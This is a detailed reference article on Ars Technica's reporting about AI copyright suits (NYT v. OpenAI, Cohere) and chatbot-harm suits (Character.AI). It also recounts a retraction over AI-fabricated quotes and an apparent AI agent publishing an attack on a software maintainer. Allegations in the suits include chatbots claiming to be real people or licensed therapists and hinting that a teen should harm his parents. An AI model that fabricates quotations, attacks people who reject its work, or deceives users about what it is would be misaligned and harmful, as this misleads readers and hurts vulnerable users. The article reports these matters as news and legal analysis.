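# Ars Technica's reporting on chatbot harm and AI copyright lawsuits

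## Ars Technica, its reporters and how a lawsuit becomes news

Ars Technica is an American news website that covers technology, science and related policy. In recent years its reporters have followed lawsuits against the companies that make AI chatbots, some brought by authors and publishers who accuse the companies of copying protected work, and others by families who blame a chatbot for a death. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a defendant in many suits of both kinds.

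Ken Fisher and Jon Stokes founded Ars Technica in 1998 to publish news and guides about computer hardware. Condé Nast, the publisher of Vogue, The New Yorker and Wired, bought it in May 2008 as part of a $25 million deal for three websites. The site makes most of its money from advertising and has sold subscriptions since 2001. Its early news items were mostly short comments on other outlets' stories, but its writers did more of their own reporting after the sale. Fisher is still editor-in-chief.

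Ashley Belanger writes about these lawsuits more often than anyone else at the site. MIT's *GPSW Class of 2020*, an alumni page, lists Belanger as a senior technology reporter at Ars Technica and a former Knight Science Journalism Project fellow. Jon Brodkin also covers the cases, as did Benj Edwards, who says he started the site's AI beat and was its senior AI reporter from 2022 to 2026.

The text of Ars Technica's articles was not available for this reference, so judgements about the coverage are based on headlines, bylines and dates, outside accounts of what particular articles reported, and a comparison with court documents, the companies' replies and other outlets' stories. Relying on headlines is a real limitation, because a headline has room for only about a dozen words, an editor may have written it, and the first line of the story may contain the qualification it lacks. A loose headline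 is therefore weak evidence that the article itself is loose.

### Condé Nast's deals and its own lawsuit

On 20 August 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced a partnership to display Condé Nast's material in ChatGPT and in SearchGPT, a search prototype. The announcement names eight magazines "and more" but doesn't name Ars Technica. The deal also covers that site. Edwards wrote a story about it for Ars Technica the next day under the headline *Ars Technica content is now available in OpenAI services*, which ronjor (2024) reproduced in a forum post.

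Axios' *OpenAI strikes search deal with Condé Nast* (2024) noted that neither company disclosed the terms. TheWrap's *Condé Nast Partners With OpenAI to Let ChatGPT Surface Work* reprints in full a memo to staff from Roger Lynch, then Condé Nast's chief executive. Lynch wrote that technology companies had eroded publishers' income for a decade and that the multi-year deal would begin to make up for some of it. He also praised OpenAI for taking publishers' rights seriously.

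Many other publishers disagree with that last point. Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*, counted around a dozen claims by news publishers against OpenAI since the end of 2023, led by The New York Times. Families, beginning with the Raines in August 2025, have sued the company over deaths. Ars Technica's reporters therefore cover lawsuits against a business that pays their owner an undisclosed amount. Nothing in the announcement or in Lynch's memo gives OpenAI a say over what the site publishes, though the contract itself is secret. A reader would have to check the site's stories about OpenAI to see whether they mention the deal.

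Davies (2026) reported in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* that the publisher had added a second multi-year agreement to the one it has with OpenAI. Lynch had disclosed the Meta deal at an internal meeting before leaving to run the toymaker Mattel.

Condé Nast is also a plaintiff. In February 2025, it and 13 other publishers sued Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses. In Advance Local Media's *Complaint* (2025), filed in federal court in New York, the publishers accuse Cohere of copying their articles to train its models and of reproducing them in answers to users. SiliconANGLE (2025) listed Ars Technica among Condé Nast's brands when it reported the suit, but that does not establish that any Ars Technica article is among the works at issue.

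The licensing deals have even helped the lawsuit somewhat. The publishers claim, among other things, that Cohere's model invents articles and attaches their brands to them. Tobitt (2025) reports in *News publishers win first round of copyright claim against AI start-up Cohere* that the judge thought users were especially likely to mistake such text for real articles because publishers had publicly announced that they license their work to other AI companies.

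If courts decide that AI companies must pay for what they copy, Condé Nast's archive becomes more valuable, so in the copyright cases its interests lie largely with the plaintiffs, even though it has a paid deal with OpenAI. It has no comparable stake on the families' side in the suits over deaths, so if the deal biased Ars Technica's coverage of those suits, the coverage would presumably be too soft on OpenAI.

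### The February 2026 retraction

On Friday 13 February 2026, Ars Technica published a story about a dispute in open-source software, unrelated to the lawsuits over deaths or copyright. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python plotting library, had rejected a code change from an account called MJ Rathbun. Shambaugh believed the account was an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks online with little supervision. A post attacking Shambaugh for "gatekeeping" then appeared on the account's website.

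The article contained quotations that Shambaugh had never said or written. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* first reported the retraction and quoted the editor's note that Fisher posted on 15 February. Fisher wrote that an AI tool had generated the quotations and that publishing them was a "serious failure of our standards". The site's rules bar AI-generated material unless it is clearly labelled and used as a demonstration. Fisher apologised to Shambaugh and said a review of recent work had found no further problems.

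Edwards, who wrote the story with Kyle Orland, took full responsibility. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) recounts the explanation he posted. While sick in bed with a fever, he had tried to extract verbatim quotes from Shambaugh's blog with an experimental tool built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The tool refused because the blog post discussed harassment. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, mistook a paraphrase it produced for Shambaugh's own words, and did not check it against the blog. He wrote that Orland had no part in the error.

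Accounts differ on when Ars Technica took the story down. TheWrap gives 15 February, the date of Fisher's note, while 404 Media reports that the site pulled it on the day of publication. The earlier date seems more reliable, because 404 Media's reporter tried the link that weekend and found it dead.

Harrison Dupré then confirmed in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that the site had dismissed Edwards. Neither Ars Technica nor Condé Nast answered questions about the dismissal. Aurich Lawson, the site's creative director, had told readers only that "the appropriate internal steps have been taken" and that a guide to the newsroom's use of AI would follow.

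The fake quotes are some reason for caution about the site's legal coverage, because court stories consist mostly of quotations from complaints, rulings and chat logs (stored records of conversations between users and chatbots). Techdirt's *Ars Fires Reporter For Accidentally Using Fake AI Quotes* called the site "refreshingly up front" about the mistake, and Ars promptly published a retraction under its editor's name, as one would hope. But the assurance that it was a single lapse comes from the site's own review. Court filings are mostly public, so anyone can check a line quoted from one against the original.

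### One claim on its way through court

A reporter has to quote a filing accurately and also convey how much it proves, which changes as a case proceeds. In an invented example, a man called Orr stops taking his blood thinner and dies of a stroke. His widow sues Brindle, a chatbot company, because she believes its chatbot told him he could safely stop.

Her case opens with a **complaint**, the document that states what the plaintiff alleges. It would probably combine several legal claims:

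- Wrongful death is a claim by relatives that someone's unlawful conduct caused a death.
- Negligence is a failure to take the care that the law requires, causing harm. The widow might argue that Brindle never tested the chatbot's medical answers.
- Product liability is responsibility for harm caused by a defective product or by a failure to warn of its dangers. In some forms it does not require proof of carelessness, which makes it attractive to plaintiffs. Brindle may reply that a chatbot is a service and not a product at all.

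All of them require the plaintiff to prove causation, meaning that the defendant's conduct led to the harm. This could be the hardest part for Orr's widow, because Orr might have stopped the drug anyway or had the stroke while still taking it.

On the day the widow files suit, a reporter can write: "The suit alleges that Brindle's chatbot told Orr he could stop his medication." A headline such as "Chatbot talked man out of life-saving drug" would state an untested claim as fact. If the complaint quotes the chat log, the reporter can quote it too, adding "according to logs included in the complaint". The attribution matters because the widow's lawyers picked the excerpts and may have left out a dozen messages in which the chatbot urged Orr to see a doctor.

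Brindle's first move may well be a **motion to dismiss**, a request to end the case early on the grounds that the alleged conduct, even if it happened, would not break the law. Companies often raise two defences at this stage. The first is Section 230, a 1996 US law that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. It protects a forum from suits over its users' posts, but a chatbot composes its own replies, and it is debatable whether those count as someone else's content. The second is that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the First Amendment, so a court cannot penalise a company for it as it could for a faulty brake.

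In deciding this motion, the judge assumes that the widow's factual allegations are true. If the motion fails, it is accurate to report that a judge has allowed the suit to go ahead, but such a ruling can read like a verdict. In the Cohere case, the publishers submitted 75 examples of alleged infringement and described 50 of them as including verbatim copies. They said that in one, the model reproduced eight of the ten paragraphs of a New Yorker article with slight changes. In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon refused to dismiss the claims that Cohere had challenged, which let the publishers pursue them but did not decide whether Cohere had infringed. Tobitt reported that the judge found the publishers had "adequately alleged" that Cohere's outputs resembled their work, and left for later Cohere's argument that any copying of their expression was minimal.

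Reporting a dismissal requires the same care. If the judge dismissed the suit because of Section 230, the court has not decided anything about what the chatbot told Orr. The judge may also let the widow amend her complaint.

If the case survives, Brindle files its **answer**, the formal reply with its denials and defences. Cohere filed one after losing its motion, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI copyright suits. The reporter can then write, "Brindle denies that its chatbot caused Orr's death and says that he ignored its warnings." This is also one side's account, so the reporter needs "says" to show that the claim is the company's, just as "alleges" showed that the earlier claims were the widow's.

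The next stage is **discovery**, in which each side must hand over evidence. Brindle hands over the complete chat log and perhaps its internal emails about medical questions, and the widow hands over her husband's medical records. If the complete log becomes public and neither side disputes it, a reporter can drop "alleges" from one part of the story and write "The log shows that the chatbot told Orr he could stop". The two sides still dispute why he stopped and what killed him.

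Much of this material may never become public, because the parties often agree on a protective order that keeps sensitive documents confidential. Plaintiffs have to hand over documents too. Law360's *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies* reports that a magistrate judge ordered the publishers suing Cohere to give it their rules on using AI in their newsrooms. Condé Nast is one of the plaintiffs, so those rules may include the policy that Fisher cited in February.

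After discovery, either side can ask for **summary judgment**, a ruling without a trial because the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts that matter. In the Cohere case, motions for summary judgment are due on 18 December 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World. If Brindle wins summary judgment, the reporter can write that "a judge ruled that the evidence could not support the widow's claim", which is much stronger than a dismissal at the start.

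Otherwise the case goes to **trial**. After the verdict, a reporter might for the first time be able to write, "The jury found that the chatbot's advice was a cause of Orr's death." In a civil case, this generally means the jurors thought it more likely than not, which is a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction. Brindle can still appeal the verdict.

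Most civil suits never get that far, and many end in a **settlement**, often on confidential terms and with no admission of fault. A reporter can then say little more than "Brindle has settled a suit that alleged its chatbot told a man to stop his medication." The company may have settled because it expected to lose, or because a trial would have cost more. Either way, no court has decided whether the allegation is true, so later reports still need the word "alleged".

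Copyright suits go through the same stages, but the central dispute is often whether the company was allowed to copy, rather than whether it did. Fair use is the US rule that allows some copying of protected work without permission. To apply it, a court weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports that news organisations asked a New York federal judge not to rule that training AI on their articles is fair use. If a company admits copying the articles, a reporter on such a case may be able to say so early on but still have to wait years to write that the copying was illegal.

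## The copyright suits and the fight over ChatGPT logs, from December 2023

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and investor, in federal court in New York on 27 December 2023. It accused them of copying millions of its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT, and of selling chatbots that repeat those articles to users. In its complaint, The New York Times (2023) alleged that GPT-4 had "memorized" many articles and would output large parts of them nearly verbatim when prompted. Its lawyers attached more than 100 pages of examples. The newspaper alleged billions of dollars in damages but did not request a specific sum, according to Bloomberg's *New York Times Sues Microsoft, OpenAI for Copyright Breaches* (2023).

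OpenAI (2024) replied on 8 January that training on public internet material is fair use and that "regurgitation", a model's repetition of its training text, is a "rare bug". It said the Times seemed to have "intentionally manipulated prompts", often by pasting in long excerpts of an article, and might have picked its examples from many attempts. The articles in those examples were years old and had spread to many other websites, which makes a model more likely to memorise them. Ian Crosby, the newspaper's lead lawyer, said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had conceded using the Times's work to build ChatGPT. In February OpenAI alleged that the Times had paid someone to hack its models, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says New York Times Used Prompt Hacking for Articles* (2024).

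Both sides could be partly right. If a model completes an article after being given a long excerpt, it has evidently stored some of the text, even if the prompt was contrived. But such a test doesn't show whether ordinary users ever get articles out of ChatGPT. The best evidence on that was in OpenAI's chat logs.

### The April 2025 ruling

On 4 April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein explained his decision on the motions to dismiss. By then he was also handling similar suits by the New York Daily News and its sister papers and by the Center for Investigative Reporting, a non-profit newsroom. Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025) reports that he let the newspapers pursue their claims of direct infringement, contributory infringement (helping others to infringe) and trademark dilution (weakening a famous name), but dismissed their unfair competition claims.

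The newspapers also accused the companies of stripping copyright notices from articles, which the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids in some circumstances. According to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025), Stein dismissed this claim against Microsoft in all three suits and against OpenAI in the Times's suit, but kept it against OpenAI in the other two.

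MLex's *News outlets' examples of alleged infringement sustain copyright claims* (2025) reported that Stein cited the 100 pages of examples in allowing the newspapers' contributory claims to proceed. Whether the Times had coaxed ChatGPT into producing them was a question for later in the case.

Both sides could present the ruling as good news. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) reported that Stein had rejected most of OpenAI's motion, while OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says the court "dismissed a number" of the Times's claims. The case has since narrowed. The newspapers dropped their main theory of contributory infringement after the Supreme Court decided Cox v. Sony, a case about an internet provider's liability for its customers' piracy. They also dropped their trademark dilution claim. In August 2026 Stein refused to let them add new theories, according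 to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026).

### The order to keep deleted chats

OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it. The newspapers argued that evidence was disappearing this way. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling discovery in the case, ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted".

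The order covered people with free and most paid ChatGPT accounts, and many developers who build on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) told users that the order exempted the Enterprise and Edu versions and customers with a zero-retention agreement. OpenAI objected that the order overrode its users' privacy choices without evidence to justify it. Stein upheld it on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That guess about motives is little evidence for an order that affected so many people, but the order only made OpenAI store the chats and did not let the newspapers see them.

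OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) records an agreement between the two sides, which Wang approved on 9 October. OpenAI has since written that it "fought" the duty "and restored our users' control", but it agreed to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, so some chats that users deleted in mid-2025 still exist. It also agreed to go on preserving chats from accounts linked to dozens of websites that the newspapers had listed.

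### From 1.4 billion chats to 20 million

The newspapers had first asked in May 2024 for chat logs related to their articles. In a later court filing, OpenAI (2025) said that it compresses old chats and stores them offline, so it cannot search them without first unpacking them all. The two sides agreed to use a sample but disagreed on its size. In May 2025 the newspapers proposed a method that would have covered more than 1.4 billion chats. OpenAI offered up to 20 million in June, and in July the newspapers asked Wang to order 120 million.

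OpenAI estimated that it would need about 12 weeks to prepare 20 million chats and 36 weeks for 120 million, according to The Decoder. OpenAI cited the computer scientist Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick, who considered the smaller sample statistically valid. The Times wanted to see how often ChatGPT had reproduced its articles and how that had changed over 23 months.

OpenAI's expert later found 24 cases of verbatim copying in the 20 million chats. That is enough to estimate a rough overall rate, but it averages about one case a month over 23 months, which is far too few to show a trend. At the same rate, 120 million chats would have contained about 144 cases, or six a month. So Berg-Kirkpatrick was right if the aim was an overall figure, but the Times had a good reason to ask for more chats.

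The newspapers accepted 20 million chats for the time being, and in August they chose them from a list of dates and similar data. In October the two sides disagreed about what OpenAI had promised. The newspapers expected the whole sample, but OpenAI wanted to search it for chats related to their articles and hand over only those. The newspapers objected that negotiating search terms would reveal their lawyers' strategy.

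### Wang's orders and the privacy objection

In *Order*, dated 7 November 2025, Wang wrote that handing over all 20 million chats was appropriate whether or not the two sides had reached an agreement. Wang found that OpenAI had failed to explain why its own removal of identifying details from the chats and the protective order already in force were not enough protection. Wang also pointed to a California case in which a judge had ordered Anthropic to hand over a sample of 5 million records.

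OpenAI made several objections:

- De-identification can fail. In 2006 AOL released the searches of 650,000 users without their names, and two Times reporters worked out who one of them was.
- A federal appeals court had ruled in a case about wiretaps that a protective order did not justify handing over thousands of irrelevant conversations.
- In a dispute over chats with a weight-loss coach, another New York judge had ordered a search for relevant chats first.
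- Anthropic had offered to hand over its sample, so the California judge never had to weigh this privacy question.
- Wang had not considered whether so large a disclosure was proportionate to the needs of the case.

The last objection is a fair criticism of the November order, which is barely two pages long and does not discuss proportionality. The AOL comparison is weaker, because AOL published its data for anyone to examine, whereas only the newspapers' lawyers and experts could see the chats, and they faced penalties for disclosing them. Ryan Kriger, a former privacy lawyer for the Federal Trade Commission, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) that he couldn't imagine those lawyers trying to identify users.

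Still, a Times spokesperson overstated the case in saying that "No ChatGPT user's privacy is at risk", as quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025), because strangers could read intimate conversations even if they could not tell whose they were. Wang herself told the two sides to keep discussing further protections.

On 2 December she refused to reconsider. She found the logs relevant both to whether OpenAI had infringed and to OpenAI's claim that the Times had manipulated evidence, according to a Reuters report in The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025). The manipulation claim is a better reason for wanting unrelated chats than any in the November order. OpenAI had argued that the Times's examples did not reflect normal use, and the newspapers could hardly test that without seeing normal use.

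A week later Wang ruled that OpenAI had to comply while it appealed to Stein. Stein affirmed her orders on 5 January 2026, finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". Under that lenient test, a judge can uphold an order even if they might have decided differently. According to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, Stein listed the limit of 20 million logs, de-identification and the protective order as protections for users. OpenAI then complied, under access controls meant to stop the newspapers from copying or printing irrelevant chats.

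### How many of the chats mattered

In November 2025 Reuters reported OpenAI's argument that 99.99% of the transcripts had nothing to do with the case. Even if that figure is right, the remaining 0.01% of the 20 million transcripts is 2,000 chats, which would be a lot of evidence in a copyright suit.

The true number was probably lower. OpenAI based its claim on the newspapers' own estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of chats would be relevant to their request, which is 200 to 1,200 chats. OpenAI's expert found even fewer, 24, but he counted only verbatim copying, which leaves out chats in which ChatGPT closely paraphrased an article.

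OpenAI's September *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the 24 cases as a rate of 0.00012% and reports that the newspapers' experts found similar or lower rates. The longest verbatim passages were 29 and 43 words. But OpenAI stores tens of billions of chats, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026). If the sample is representative, there would be about 12,000 such cases in every 10 billion chats.

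Deliberate attempts to extract articles produced more. The newspapers' experts used over 250 million prompts, some on models that the public cannot use. According to OpenAI, they got parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and on average less than 4.4% of the text of each. So even by OpenAI's account, its models memorised some news articles, but the figures also support its claim that ordinary users rarely receive them word for word.

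### What happened after January 2026

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million de-identified logs. The logs predate OpenAI's filter to block regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary* (2026). Wang also found that a witness OpenAI chose to testify on its behalf had not prepared properly, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reported.

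In July the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had misled them and the court about its ability to search its training data and chat logs (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They said that it already had large collections of searchable, de-identified chats when it persuaded them to accept the 20 million, and that it had deleted or compressed billions of others. "OpenAI lied", Crosby said in a statement quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If the court agrees, OpenAI's offer of 20 million chats will look much less reasonable than it did in 2025, and so will its warnings about how long a larger sample would take. The motion was still pending in September.

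The extra logs do not seem to have changed the findings much. PPC Land reports that the two sides' experts identified 68 alleged regurgitations in 108 million chats in their first reports, or about one in 1.6 million. The 24 cases in the first sample were about one in 830,000. The experts may have searched the two sets differently, so the lower rate doesn't prove that copying was rarer in the older chats.

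### Ars Technica's three headlines

Ars Technica ran *OpenAI offers 20 million user chats in ChatGPT lawsuit. NYT wants 120 million.* (Belanger, August 2025) while Wang was considering the size of the sample. The headline is accurate and gives each side's number, but "offers" slightly favors OpenAI, which was trying to limit what it had to produce. The headline also omits why the numbers differed and that the newspapers had started at 1.4 billion.

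*OpenAI slams court order that lets NYT read 20 million complete user chats* (Brodkin, November 2025) gives OpenAI's view. Its headline clearly attributes the criticism to OpenAI but not the description of the order, which is the more misleading part. Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over de-identified chats under a protective order, and only lawyers and experts could read them. Someone who saw only the headline might picture Times reporters browsing named users' conversations. A shorter headline could have been more accurate, such as "OpenAI slams order to give NYT lawyers 20 million de-identified chats."

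Bloomberg Law's headline, *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025), also doesn't mention that the logs were de-identified, although the first sentence of the story calls them "anonymized". Ars Technica's story may have mentioned this just as early.

*News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs. Now they want more.* (Belanger, January 2026) reports the result from the publishers' side. "News orgs" is more accurate than "NYT" because several publishers had asked for the logs, and "win" is fair after Stein's ruling. "Now they want more" makes the publishers sound greedy, but they had told the court when they accepted 20 million logs that they would keep seeking a larger sample. Two months after the headline, Wang gave them 88 million more. The headline again doesn't mention de-identification.

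None of the three headlines favours the publishers' case, and the one from November favours OpenAI's. This is some evidence against a bias towards Condé Nast's interests as a publisher, but three headlines are too few to rule it out.

### The law in late 2026

No court has yet decided whether OpenAI's use of news articles was fair. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies in suits by book authors. In Bartz v. Anthropic, the judge called training "among the most transformative" uses that many people will see in their lifetimes, meaning that it serves a very different purpose from the original books. In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria also found fair use, but he considered the evidence in the record thin. OpenAI says the two decisions confirm its position. But The Rio Times notes in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026) that one of the judges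 also said such copying will often be illegal.

Chhabria's ruling is also useful to the newspapers. He suggested that AI output could harm authors by flooding the market with competing work, even if it copied none of their sentences, and that news might be especially vulnerable. The newspapers now argue that someone could use OpenAI's models to generate a million news-style articles for about $6,800.

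Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books. The settlement set no precedent on whether training is legal, but it suggests that a company may have to pay a lot for how it obtained its copies, even if a judge approves of how it used them. The newspapers make a related argument about a collection of more than 1.8 million Times articles, which OpenAI obtained under a licence limited to non-commercial research and education. OpenAI denies fine-tuning GPT-3 on the collection.

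On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a rival search tool on case summaries from the legal database Westlaw. The court held that this was not fair use but distinguished the tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI also argues its training differs from ROSS's. Neither the Third Circuit's decision nor the California rulings bind Stein, whose court is in the Second Circuit.

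OpenAI, Microsoft and the newspapers, which are suing over more than 10.8 million works, asked Stein for summary judgment on 4 September 2026. OpenAI's economist found that ChatGPT had not reduced visits to the newspapers' websites. The newspapers reply that the companies have the burden of proving they did no harm. Much of the evidence on this point is redacted in the public filings, so outsiders can't properly compare the two accounts. The US Justice Department backed fair use for training that month, according to the law professor Matthew Sag.

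Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and PCMag, also sued OpenAI in April 2025, and USA Today's owner and several of its newspapers followed in October 2026, according to Law360's *USA Today Adds To Pile Of Newspaper Suits Against OpenAI*.

Stein had not ruled by 2 November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), and the case was still pending later that month. His decision on training may not end the dispute over what ChatGPT tells its users. The newspapers have not yet asked for judgment against OpenAI on those claims because they want the court to first decide whether OpenAI misled them about the logs.

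## The Character.AI suits, October 2024 to the 2026 settlement

Megan Garcia, a Florida lawyer, filed her suit ten months after The New York Times sued OpenAI. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* calls hers the first wrongful death suit against an AI chatbot company. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14. He had spent much of the previous ten months on Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, mostly talking to ones that imitated figures from Game of Thrones.

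The *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) names as defendants the app's operator, Character Technologies; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; Google; and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Garcia's claims included wrongful death, negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices.

She alleged that the company designed its characters to pass for people. They stuttered and wrote "Uhm", and many insisted they were real when users asked. Some posed as licensed therapists. The app did not confirm users' ages or let them block indecent content, and it was rated for ages 12 and up until August 2024. These details come from the court's summary of the allegations, attached to *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025).

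The claims against Google depend on the app's history. Shazeer and De Freitas had built a chatbot model called LaMDA at Google, but in 2021 the company refused to release it, citing its safety policies. They left and founded Character Technologies. Google later supplied the start-up with computing power, and in August 2024 it licensed the start-up's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both men. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was "invented and initially built at Google". Google could also pay far more in damages than a start-up could.

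Causation would have been difficult to prove. In the last exchange quoted in Garcia's complaint, Setzer asked a character about coming home to her and it urged him to do so, but neither mentioned suicide. The ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* reports that screenshots of an earlier conversation show the chatbot asking whether he was considering suicide and then dismissing a reason he gave for hesitating. A therapist who didn't know about the app had diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder, and thought social media was to blame. The companies could have used that at trial to argue for other causes.

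Garcia told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that her lawyers had read more messages from her son's last minutes, but she couldn't read them because Character.AI claimed they were trade secrets. OpenAI, by contrast, had cited its users' privacy when it resisted handing over chat logs. Garcia's testimony and the ruling quote the final exchange in slightly different words, and the ruling misdates it to 2025, so a reporter relying on the ruling could print the wrong date.

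### The Texas suit

Axios' *Chatbot companions pose dangers to teens* (2024) reported that parents in Texas filed a federal product liability suit against Character.AI and its founders on 9 December 2024. Their children were alive, so the case did not depend on the cause of a death. The parents of the two minors alleged that the company should have known its product could become addictive and worsen anxiety and depression, according to Michigan Public (2024).

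The suits' best-known evidence was a screenshot of a character's message to a teenager about his parents' limits on screen time. Axios wrote that the message encouraged him to kill his parents. Popular Science's headline was "AI chatbot suggested a teen kill his parents, lawsuit claims", and NPR's headline used "hinted". The character had compared such limits to abuse that might drive a child to murder, so "hinted" seems the most accurate.

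The two suits also sought different remedies. Garcia's lawyers mainly wanted compensation, along with the deletion of models built on improperly obtained data. Popular Science reported that the Texas families wanted a more permanent remedy.

Such suits can involve severe harm without a death. In testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), an unnamed mother with her own case against Character.AI said her son had needed psychiatric hospital care and was living in a treatment centre under constant monitoring.

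### The defences

Character Technologies moved to dismiss Garcia's suit in January 2025. Its lawyers argued that the First Amendment barred every claim, because courts had consistently dismissed suits that blamed media companies for harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. The precedents they cited included a 1980s suit by parents who blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's death. AEI, a think tank, found a great deal of case law supporting the company.

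The company relied on its users' right to receive speech rather than its own right to speak. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman explains that this argument was attractive because the company did not have to say who authors a chatbot's words, so it could still deny being their publisher in a defamation case, for example.

Garcia replied that the First Amendment protects speech, not a machine's predicted text, and would not protect output this harmful in any case, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025). The National Constitution Center adds that she thought output could be speech only if a human intended to express something through it. She and the judge both cited an old case about Blackie, a talking cat. Its owners had tried to assert its free speech rights, but the appeals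 court held that Blackie was not a person. Goldman calls the comparison a strawman because nobody had claimed rights for the chatbot itself.

Google argued that it had not made or distributed the app. A spokesperson told the ABA Journal that Google "has never had a role in designing or managing" Character.AI's models. In court, Google's lawyers described the company as an investor and supplier of services.

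### What the judge decided in May 2025

Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando ruled on 21 May 2025, taking Garcia's factual allegations as true. She dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the alleged conduct was directed at Setzer and not at his mother, and let the rest proceed. Alphabet left the case at Garcia's request, and the founders could later renew their argument that a Florida court lacked jurisdiction over them.

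Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young men who could not buy beer. But the company still had to show that a chatbot's output is speech. Its lawyers had compared chatbots to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, but Conway found that they had not adequately explained the similarity. She also drew on an opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a human has made any expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output is speech "at this stage", but she did not rule that it isn't speech.

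Conway also limited her ruling on products, treating the app as a product only so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". A missing age check could therefore support a product liability claim, but a character's romantic messages alone could not. She made this distinction somewhat less clear by adding that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

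Some accounts overstated Conway's ruling. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* is wrong about speech and omits her condition about products. Courthouse News reported that she had said the company's language models "are not speech", although it then quoted her more cautious wording. Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, writes that she found that chatbot output lacks the human intent that speech requires. A news report on a Middle Tennessee State University site kept the words "at this stage", and MLex reported that the question was still open.

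Conway let Garcia pursue Google on two theories. One was that Google had supplied a defective component, the model, and taken a substantial part in building it into the app. The other was that it had knowingly helped Character Technologies do wrong. Conway thought Google's internal research into LaMDA's dangers could support an inference that it knew the product was defective. Goldman worries that the component theory could make any company that licenses out a language model liable for what others build with it. He also points out that Google might later have shown that the problems its staff raised in 2021 had been fixed. Google said it strongly disagreed with the decision, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025).

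Conway did not rule on Section 230. As of October 2025, no court had decided whether it covers AI-generated text, according to *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026).

### FIRE's objection

Character Technologies asked Conway for permission to appeal immediately. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, backed the request in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). The digital rights groups CDT and EFF took the same side in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025).

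FIRE mainly argued that arranging words into intelligible messages is speech, whatever tool is used. It said developers make expressive choices when they select training material and fine-tune a model, and users make more when they write prompts. FIRE noted that Barrett was writing only for herself and had said only that the law "might" differ for AI. It also argued that denying AI output is speech contradicts defamation suits over chatbot output, because something that isn't speech cannot defame anyone. Finally, it asked whether the government could forbid chatbots to criticise officials if AI output had no protection.

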